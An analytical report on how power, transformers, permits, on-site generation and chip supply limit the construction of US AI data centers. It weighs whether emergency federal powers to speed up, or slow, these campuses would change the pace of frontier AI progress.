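Getting equipment could also be the slowest task. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* says that transformers now take four or five years to arrive, much longer than Wood Mackenzie's average. If a campus had to wait 60 months for its transformers, a priority order that cut the wait to 12 months would save only a year of construction time, because another task would then be the slowest. A faster grid connection alone would save nothing, because the campus would still be waiting for transformers.

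### How much of this the government could achieve

Federal powers cover only part of each task, because states and counties issue many of the permits, most large transformers come from foreign factories, and utilities have to build the lines.

Suppose studies take 12 of the 48 months needed for a grid connection, and FERC cuts them to three. If permits also took three months, the campus would open after 48 months instead of 66. That 18-month saving seems a more realistic upper estimate for a developer who wants ordinary, uninterrupted service.

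A developer who accepts occasional power cuts could save more time. Camus, Princeton and encoord's *Flexible Data Centers* (2025) finds that data centers can reach full operation years sooner if they combine a flexible connection with their own new power supplies. Google paid for the study and reviewed it before publication, but the three organizations say the conclusions are their own.

Developers can also save time by rearranging their own work. If the developer in the example requested the grid connection on the first day, while still applying for permits, the campus would open after 54 months instead of 66. Faster permits would then save no time, because permits and construction together take only 32 months. The developer would risk losing its deposits if a county later refused the project, but a large AI company might accept that risk to open a year earlier.

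### How quickly private campuses have opened

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, uses satellite images and permits to track the largest American data centers. Their construction has taken from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Epoch AI counts from when it can see land clearing or other construction, so its figures leave out earlier waits for permits and grid connections and can't be compared directly with the 66 months in the example.

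xAI is the fastest builder. It built its first Colossus data center in Memphis, with 100,000 AI chips, in four months in 2024. For the larger Colossus 2, crews began clearing land in February 2025, next to a building that was already there. By Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates, the first 239 megawatts of computing were running by mid-October, less than eight months later, and the site reached 946 megawatts in June 2026. These figures cover the computing equipment alone and leave out cooling.

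The first 200 megawatts of xAI's Colossus 2 took roughly half the 15 months that SemiAnalysis gave for comparable sites. SemiAnalysis thought the site could reach a gigawatt three months after that, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, but it took about eight months to get close.

At OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, work began in May 2024, and the first building was fully running 16 months later. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that all eight buildings, with 824 megawatts of computing, were running by November 2026, after 29 months. But the site already had a 200-megawatt substation from 2022, which was enough for the first two buildings. Pandey and colleagues say that large data centers opening in 2024 and 2025 generally secured their power in 2022 and 2023, before the rush for power. A developer starting today without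 a power supply could not match that speed just by copying Abilene's construction methods.

Data center construction generally seems to be getting faster. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), based on satellite monitoring of 138 projects, reports that build times have fallen by five months. SynMax sells this data. The figure covers only projects that broke ground, so it leaves out developers still waiting for power or permits.

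### Starting before the grid arrives

Many developers now use "bridge power", running a data center on generators until the grid connection is ready. The lead times below for several kinds of equipment come from Pandey and colleagues, except the one for fuel cells, which RaboResearch attributes to Oracle.

| Equipment | Typical wait | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| Turbine adapted from a jet engine | 18 to 36 months | $1,700 to $2,000 |
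| Industrial gas turbine | 12 to 36 months | $1,500 to $1,800 |
| Gas engine | 15 to 24 months | $1,700 to $2,000 |
| Fuel cell | about 90 days | $3,000 to $4,000 |

xAI avoided much of the wait by renting turbines and engines mounted on trucks. It also installed large batteries, because the power use of chips training a model can jump or fall by megawatts in less than a second. Batteries respond quickly enough to smooth out these swings, which could otherwise trip the generators.

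A campus without a grid connection needs spare generators in case some fail. For a 200-megawatt campus, Pandey and colleagues describe 26 engines of 11 megawatts each. Normally, 23 run at about 80% of their capacity, and if one fails, the others increase their output slightly. The remaining three allow for maintenance. A campus used only for training can have fewer spares, since a training run can resume after an interruption. Once the campus connects to the grid, the generators can provide backup power, so the developer doesn't need to buy diesel backup generators.

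If gas engines that take 24 months replaced the grid connection in the illustrative timetable, and the campus no longer needed the slowest transformers, it would open after 42 months instead of 66. Cutting permitting to three months would reduce that to 33 months. A priority order that delivered the engines in 12 months would save only 4 months, because the buildings would still take 20 months to construct. On-site power therefore makes permits more important, especially air permits, which are the subject of the lawsuit over xAI's turbines in Mississippi.

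### What on-site power costs

RaboResearch estimates that on-site gas power costs $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour, compared with $90 to $95 from the grid. For a campus using a gigawatt all year, the difference would be between $45 million and $660 million. On-site power costs more partly because the developer must pay for generators that mostly stand idle.

AI companies can afford the extra cost of on-site power if the alternative is to wait. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of AI computing earns $10 billion to $12 billion a year in rent, so even the highest extra cost would be about 6% of revenue. By their figures, opening 200 megawatts six months early brings in $1 billion or more. Modo Energy, which analyzes power markets, finds a larger price gap, with on-site gas at $125 and grid power at $66. But it calculates that the whole on-site power bill would be about 13% of revenue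 under one lower-priced computing contract and 5% to 6% under several higher-priced ones.

A later SemiAnalysis article, *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), makes the much stronger claim that an AI company could recover the cost of an off-grid power plant in 20 days. It estimates that a plant for a gigawatt of computing costs about $5 billion, and that the company could earn $100 billion a year by selling the use of its models from that gigawatt. The revenue figure assumes that customers will buy everything the data center can produce at today's prices, and it doesn't apply to chips that are training new models. But on-site power looks worthwhile even at the lower rental figure.

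xAI's turbines also disturb people who live nearby. Scientific American compares the noise to a plane that never leaves, despite a $7 million sound wall.

### Why others can't simply copy xAI

Developers have announced far more on-site power than they have built. In March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* reported that data centers worldwide had 2 gigawatts of on-site gas power running and about 114 gigawatts planned. In the United States, about 3 gigawatts of data centers should be running on their own power by the end of 2026, according to SemiAnalysis and Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, expects 5 to 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027, depending on delays.

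The supply of truck-mounted generators is also limited. According to Cleanview, xAI accounts for 67% of the order book of Solaris, its main turbine rental company. The next developer may have to buy new generators and wait a year or more for them.

Several projects have run into problems that new generators would not solve:

- New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for one of OpenAI's campuses, which will probably miss its 2027 opening date.
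- Nebius, a cloud company working with Microsoft, has struggled to get an air permit for a 400-megawatt gas plant in New Jersey.
- Fermi America's huge off-grid campus in Texas has stalled because it has no tenant, and without one it can't raise the money to build.

Holbrook and colleagues report that the first two projects have turned to fuel cells, which pollute less. A federal priority rating would not have helped any of the three, because the first two needed state approval and the third needed a customer.

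### Projects on federal land

There is no evidence yet that projects on federal land can open sooner than private ones. The table compares them with private campuses, including one in Shackelford County, Texas, described in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

| Site | Land | Starting point | Finishing point | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Private | Land clearing, February 2025 | 946 megawatts of computing, June 2026 | under 16 months |
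| Abilene | Private | Land clearing, May 2024 | 824 megawatts of computing, November 2026 | 29 months |
| Shackelford County | Private | Construction, mid-2025 | Full campus, late 2028 (projected) | over 3 years |
| Fort Bliss | Army | Developer selected, March 2026 | First operations by September 2027 (target) | up to 18 months |
| Dugway | Army | Developer selected, March 2026 | First operations, fiscal 2029 (target) | 2.5 to 3.5 years |
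| Paducah | DOE | Developers selected, July 2026 | Completion in 2031 (planned) | about 5 years |
| Portsmouth | DOE and private | Announced, March 2026 | Completion after six years of construction (planned) | at least 6 years |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the federal sites because it counts their time from before leases and environmental review, but counts the private sites' time only from when construction is visible. Paducah and Portsmouth are also larger than Colossus 2 and include big power plants. However, the table leaves out the eight months the U.S. Department of Energy spent choosing partners for Paducah. With those months included, Paducah's timetable is closer to that of an ordinary private project waiting for the grid than to xAI's.

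Bazilian and Owens argue in *The Federal AI Land Rush Is an Execution Test* (2026) that controlling the site can remove only one of several bottlenecks. Fort Bliss could be an early test of this. If the data center there opens by September 2027, the Army will have shown that it can get at least a first phase running about as quickly as a good private developer.

### Published estimates of what reforms could achieve

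Most published estimates do not give the number of months a typical project would save. The most detailed, *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) by the nonprofit research organization RAND, instead estimates how much extra power capacity reforms could make available by 2030. RAND's researchers started with 66 barriers and chose 17 that the federal government could help address by that year.

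| Type of reform | Extra capacity by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Faster permits and better use of federal land | 16 to 54 gigawatts |
| Easier grid connections for power plants | 65 to 130 gigawatts |
| Better use of existing power lines | 0 to 7 gigawatts or more |
| More use of backup and on-site generators | 11 to 106 gigawatts |
| Total | 92 to 297 gigawatts |

The ranges are wide, and RAND warns against treating them as precise forecasts. Its total is the sum of the four rows, although RAND says faster permits will save little time while grid connections remain backlogged. Any one of these reforms carried out alone would therefore likely save less time than its row suggests.

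In an earlier RAND paper, *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race*, Arciniegas Rueda, Bain and colleagues (2025) favor reusing old power stations. They single out the Rockport plant in Indiana, which they think could provide 4.2 gigawatts by 2030. They rate Portsmouth as a medium-potential site that DOE investment could improve.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants faster construction, argues most directly for emergency powers. It proposes "Special Compute Zones" where companies could quickly build AI campuses of at least 5 gigawatts. The government would use the Defense Production Act to speed up permits and address parts shortages, and would exempt some federal financing from detailed environmental review. In return, companies would have to protect their AI models better against theft.

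The early 2025 proposal assumes that a developer can build an efficient gas plant in as little as three years. That now looks optimistic for a new buyer without a priority order, given the current wait for large turbines. In a talk, *Compute in America*, Datta, who works at the institute, blames litigation risk for much of the delay in permitting and cites a power line that took a decade to get approved. Defense Production Act orders have also led to lawsuits.

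Emily Domenech, who heads the federal Permitting Council, said in February 2026 that reviewing a data center, its power plant and its transmission line as one project had cut the time per project by 25% (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Permitting Council Introduces Faster Data Center Permitting Process*, 2026). In the illustrative timetable, that would cut permitting from 12 months to 9. American Action Forum predicts that FERC's June 2026 orders on grid connections will lead to "highly compressed" timelines but doesn't say how many months a data center would save.

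### Does a lack of power slow rich companies much?

In a December 2025 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, Anson Ho and three colleagues argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. The power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which gives this view some support. A company that can pay a few percent of its revenue for on-site power doesn't have to wait for a transmission line, so emergency powers might save it only a few months.

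CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* argues instead that how quickly a site can get electricity should guide officials' near-term use of emergency powers. Waits are long in some areas. RaboResearch reports that the utility AEP Ohio cannot reliably serve any of 13 gigawatts of new data center demand until late 2031.

Both arguments have merit, but they apply to different developers. xAI, OpenAI and Microsoft can order generators before they know exactly when they will need them. A smaller developer may be unable to raise $5 billion for a power plant until it has a tenant, and the tenant may refuse to sign until the developer has secured power. A quicker grid connection could save that developer years. Even the richest companies may need faster connections later if they run out of places where states will permit gas plants of this size.

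### Britain and China

In January 2025 the British government announced AI Growth Zones, areas where it would speed up construction by helping data centers get planning permission and electricity. It named Culham in Oxfordshire as the first. The zones resemble the American program for federal land and share its weakness, which is that permission to build does not supply electricity. Mytton notes in *AI's power problem* that Britain paused new applications to connect to the grid.

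A small country also has less electricity to spare. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 gigawatts of data centers would use about 90% of the power Britain generates. British ministers can make it easier to build a few very large campuses, but they could not match American plans just by approving projects faster.

In China, electricity rarely delays a data center. Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology who toured the country's AI sites, wrote that people there treated energy as a "solved problem" (reported in Fortune, 2025). The American AI company Anthropic said in July 2025 that China had added more than 400 gigawatts of power capacity in a year, while the United States had added several dozen. China built its power surplus over many years, and an American president could not create one with emergency orders.

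China has plentiful electricity but not the largest AI data centers. One of its biggest, run by Huawei at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to a November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Huawei makes far fewer advanced chips than the American company Nvidia. If American developers ran short of chips too, they could get grid connections faster and still lack the chips to fill their buildings.

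### How emergency powers can cause delays

A project that relies on an emergency permit may lose time in court. The campus with on-site engines opens after 33 months if its permits take three months, and after 42 months if they take the ordinary 12. If a judge halts construction for two years after the quick permits are issued, the campus opens after 53 months. On timing alone, the quick permits are the better choice only if the chance of such a halt is below 45%.

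The same two-year halt would not delay a campus that was waiting 48 months for a grid connection, because its buildings take only 20 months to construct. But the quick permit helps that campus less if the developer can request a connection before getting permits.

A priority order for one campus could also cause more delay across the industry than it prevents, if it delays a transformer that a utility needs to connect three other campuses. The official who approves the order may never learn about those delays, because nobody has to report which projects the transformer was meant for.

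Investors must also consider whether a policy will last, since a new president can revoke an executive order, as Trump did with Biden's order on federal sites. The Institute for Progress notes that the chips in a data center last about four years, while a gas plant may take 20 years to pay for itself. It says that when investors can't predict what regulators will do, they demand higher returns or avoid the project. A developer with ordinary permits and a signed utility contract may therefore be able to borrow sooner than one with a faster approval that the next president could withdraw.

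## Would faster construction mean faster progress in frontier AI?

Opening one large campus early would give a leading AI developer a head start of a few weeks. If every campus opened six months early, computing power could reach each level up to six months sooner, but only if chipmakers could supply the chips that much earlier.

### How electricity becomes computing power

A data center's power supply limits how many chips it can run. AI companies use the chips to test research ideas, train new models and answer customers' requests (inference). More computing power lets a company run more experiments at once and train larger models on more data. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models, the most capable ones, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

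To compare different chips, researchers convert them into the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same number of calculations per second. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
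| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its power capacity over time. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its power capacity tripled each year, while its computing power roughly quadrupled because newer chips do more calculations with the same electricity. A gigawatt supported the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s in 2023 and about 900,000 in 2025.

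Google's Gemini 4 Argon model, released in October 2026, scored above the company's earlier trend, and Google credited more computing power and organizational investment, according to the news site Decrypt. This supports the link between computing power and capability, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from each cause.

### From an early campus to days of progress

Suppose a developer has 10 gigawatts of data centers and its computing power grows fourfold a year. Opening a 1-gigawatt campus early would increase its computing power by 10%, which would otherwise take about 25 days (ln(1.1)/ln(4) of a year).

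The growth rate needs some updating. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year in November 2026 and OpenAI's threefold. Chips have also become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so computing power is probably growing about fivefold a year at Anthropic and fourfold at OpenAI. Across the industry, the computing power of chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. The table shows how far ahead an extra gigawatt would put a developer at each of these rates.

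| Developer's existing capacity | Growing 2.5-fold a year | Growing fourfold | Growing fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 gigawatts | 162 days | 107 days | 92 days |
| 5 gigawatts | 73 days | 48 days | 41 days |
| 10 gigawatts | 38 days | 25 days | 22 days |
| 20 gigawatts | 19 days | 13 days | 11 days |

OpenAI was close to the first row of the table at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and reports that OpenAI expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. A campus that would have greatly increased OpenAI's capacity a year ago will therefore soon be a small part of it.

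Most of the head start also disappears by the time the campus would have opened anyway. If it opens a year early, the developer's computing power has quadrupled by the end of that year. The remaining advantage is the extra work the campus did, which the larger fleet of data centers could do in about nine days. The figure is the same if the campus opens only six months early. That advantage could still matter if the developer used the campus to finish an important model before a rival did.

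The result is very different if every campus opens sooner. If a developer's computing power grows fourfold a year, opening all its campuses six months early would double the computing power it has at any given date. A reform that saved every project 18 months, a realistic upper estimate for the powers now available, would in principle bring forward 18 months of growth, but developers would need eight times as many chips at any given date as they would have needed without the reform.

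The effect also depends on how a developer uses the extra capacity. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its computing power for research and training and the other half for inference. In the 10-gigawatt example, if it used a new campus entirely for research, its research capacity would rise by 20%, which is worth 48 days. If it used the campus to serve customers, research would gain nothing directly, though the revenue could pay for more chips later.

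These figures measure growth in computing power, but AI capability also depends on better methods. If half of progress came from new methods that arrived on the same schedule regardless of computing power, 25 days of growth in computing power would bring better models forward by only about 12 days. The true share is uncertain, partly because researchers need computing power to find and test new methods.

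### Chips and memory

Huawei's data center at Horinger shows why electricity alone isn't enough. It has about a fourteenth of the computing power of xAI's Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the data center has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power.

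Horinger lags partly because its chips do less computing per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the chips and other computing equipment there use 170 megawatts, compared with 946 at Colossus 2 in June. The fourteenfold gap arises because Colossus 2 has about 5.6 times as much power for computing and gets about 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt.

Huawei can't easily close that gap with more electricity, because it doesn't have enough chips. By August 2026, Horinger had used an estimated 11% of all the Ascend 910C chips Huawei had sold. The Chinese developer DeepSeek faces the same constraint. TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 newer Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia that could eventually use about a gigawatt, but that the schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

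A lack of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside an AI chip and feeds it data, is a major cause of Huawei's shortage. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

American developers can buy far better chips, but they still depend on a limited world supply. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of those were running if buyers took three months to install them, or 12 million if they took six. With chip production unchanged, eliminating the delay would have raised the world's working capacity by 25% in the first case and 67% in the second. The industry grew roughly threefold that year, so these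 gains equal about two and a half and five and a half months of growth, respectively.

That is roughly the most that faster construction could achieve in the short run. The shorter delay looks more likely, since the cloud company CoreWeave said its installation time had fallen from about three months to weeks by late 2025. The limit could rise over several years, because chipmakers might expand faster if they knew their customers would have powered buildings ready. But developers may already time their chip orders to match their buildings, so a short installation time doesn't prove that power is plentiful.

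A new gigawatt campus would also take a noticeable share of current chip output. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to about 2 million H100s. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of chips to power, a 1-gigawatt campus would need nearly half of those shipments. If no spare chips were available, building one campus faster would leave another empty for longer.

### Money and research ideas

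Developers can pay for faster growth for now. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected capital spending at nearly $700 billion for 2026, and said the industry still wasn't buying enough computing power to meet demand. In August, an Epoch AI case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But Epoch AI had found in June that spending by five of these companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations that year.

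Money could become a much tighter limit within a few years. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. If two developers start with 20% of the total and their share grows by a third each year, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they can't grow much faster than chip production. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold annual growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Emergency permits would do little to relieve a shortage of money.

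The evidence is mixed on whether AI is speeding up AI research. A section of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) safety report is headed "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D," meaning that AI tools were not yet speeding up the company's research as a whole. Six weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026).

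METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, found a much larger effect at Anthropic. Its November estimate was that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research and saw no bottleneck that would stop it.

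If METR is right, early capacity could be worth more than the table suggests, because a developer could use it to run more AI agents as researchers as well as more experiments. But those agents might also find ways to do more with existing chips. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI, so better hardware and software can partly replace new buildings.

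China's progress is another reason to doubt a tight link between computing power and capability. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure but at parity with China in AI models. Chinese developers have kept their models competitive despite having far fewer chips, so an extra 10% of computing power may not give an American company a lasting lead in model quality.

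### Who would get the capacity?

A federal power that speeds up construction doesn't by itself determine who uses the chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers in the first table together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller AI companies, recommendation systems, scientific models and many other uses. About half of Google's machine learning capacity goes to its cloud business.

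A company can also rent its data center to a competitor after it opens. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of its first Colossus data center and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. If the government had sped up construction of Colossus to help xAI, it would have ended up helping one of xAI's main rivals.

If five developers with 10 gigawatts each equally shared a 1-gigawatt campus that was finished early, each would gain only about five days, and none would move ahead of the others. If the campus went to ordinary cloud customers instead, frontier research might not speed up at all. Customers would have plenty of use for it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year, while supply is growing three- to fourfold.

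A shortage of capacity may also delay the release of an already trained model. Quartz (2026) reported that in April 2026 OpenAI pointed its investors to an analysis suggesting that Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to a few partners because it lacked capacity. OpenAI was promoting its own advantage over a competitor, so this is weak evidence about Anthropic's reasons. Still, building capacity sooner could plausibly sometimes speed up a model's public release more than its development.

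A single national project would gain much more time than faster construction would. Pooling the computing power of all five developers at the end of 2025 would have given the project about 3.5 times as much as OpenAI had alone. If computing power grows fourfold a year, that is equivalent to almost 11 months of growth. However, the government would have to take capacity away from paying customers and get rival companies to work together, and the disruption could easily use up some of those months.

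### The case for state-led acceleration

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for a national effort in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to match human AI researchers by about 2027 and then to speed up its own development. He argued that the leading country could gain a decisive military advantage and that private companies could not protect such technology from foreign spies. He predicted that the US government would take charge of the work, and he wanted the largest data centers built on American soil, with more gas power and fewer regulatory obstacles. He also thought a comfortable lead would give the United States time to address safety problems.

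In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every domain. It wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also proposed giving the project's supplies a DX rating, the higher of the two defense priority ratings.

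The federal government chose to support private companies instead. Biden and Trump both offered federal land to commercial developers, and OpenAI and its partners announced their $500 billion Stargate venture in January 2025 as a private investment. That November, Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared it to the Manhattan Project, but it is meant to apply AI to scientific research using government data and computers.

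Aschenbrenner was close to right about the size of data centers. He expected the largest one in about 2026 to need a gigawatt of power and contain the equivalent of a million H100s, and Colossus 2 now has slightly more computing power than that. But a private company built Colossus 2 without emergency powers, which weakens his case for a government takeover.

Supporters of acceleration can still argue that faster construction could matter in later years. China's rapid construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap in AI, according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026). If Huawei solved its chip problems, China could fill large campuses quickly while American developers waited for transmission lines. New lines take many years, so the United States would need to start on them well before Huawei caught up. This supports permanent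 grid reform more than a 90-day emergency order.

### The case against

The urgency of faster construction is doubtful while China's chip shortage lasts. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia and consider it unlikely to catch up by 2030. The computing power of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, Colossus 2's lead over Horinger equals more than two years of growth, so 25 more days would add little.

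Faster progress also gives safety researchers less time to find flaws in one generation of models before the next arrives, and governments less time to write rules. Aschenbrenner hopes that a lead would allow time for safety work, but it would do so only if the leader eventually slows down, and competition among American companies makes that difficult. A power that helps all of these companies equally speeds up their competition without making it easier for any of them to pause.

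A national project could also provoke other countries. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would try to sabotage an open American bid for AI dominance. Large data centers, whether private or public, are easy to find and hard to defend, but a rival might see more reason to attack a declared government program.

### Using the same control to slow AI

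A government that can speed up AI through its control of power and sites can also slow it down. It could refuse leases on federal land, attach conditions to grid connections or require safety tests for a priority rating. Mowshowitz, who thinks AI could soon improve itself with disastrous results, writes that "we could stop the labs." *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legislation in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

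Large campuses would be relatively easy to supervise. Epoch AI already publicly tracks 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. A government could also demand electricity bills and inspect the buildings.

Delaying a single campus would do little to slow progress, for the same reason that hastening one does little to speed it up. In the 10-gigawatt example, the delay would set the developer back about 25 days. Even a complete halt to construction would leave existing data centers running, and Epoch AI notes that companies can research and train new models with a fixed amount of computing power. Switching off half of a developer's capacity would have a much larger effect, setting its computing power back by six months if that power were growing fourfold a year.

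The legal basis for slowing AI this way is weak. DOE can order data centers to switch to backup power during an electricity shortage, but Congress did not write section 202(c) to control what their computers do. A president who used it to stop a training run would face the question DOE faced over the Campbell coal plant, which is whether there was really an electricity emergency. New legislation would be much more likely to survive a court challenge.

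A slowdown would also have to cover developers' data centers abroad, or developers could move their training there. Other countries might keep building too, but the United States leads in chips, so it could slow down for some time before China had more computing power.
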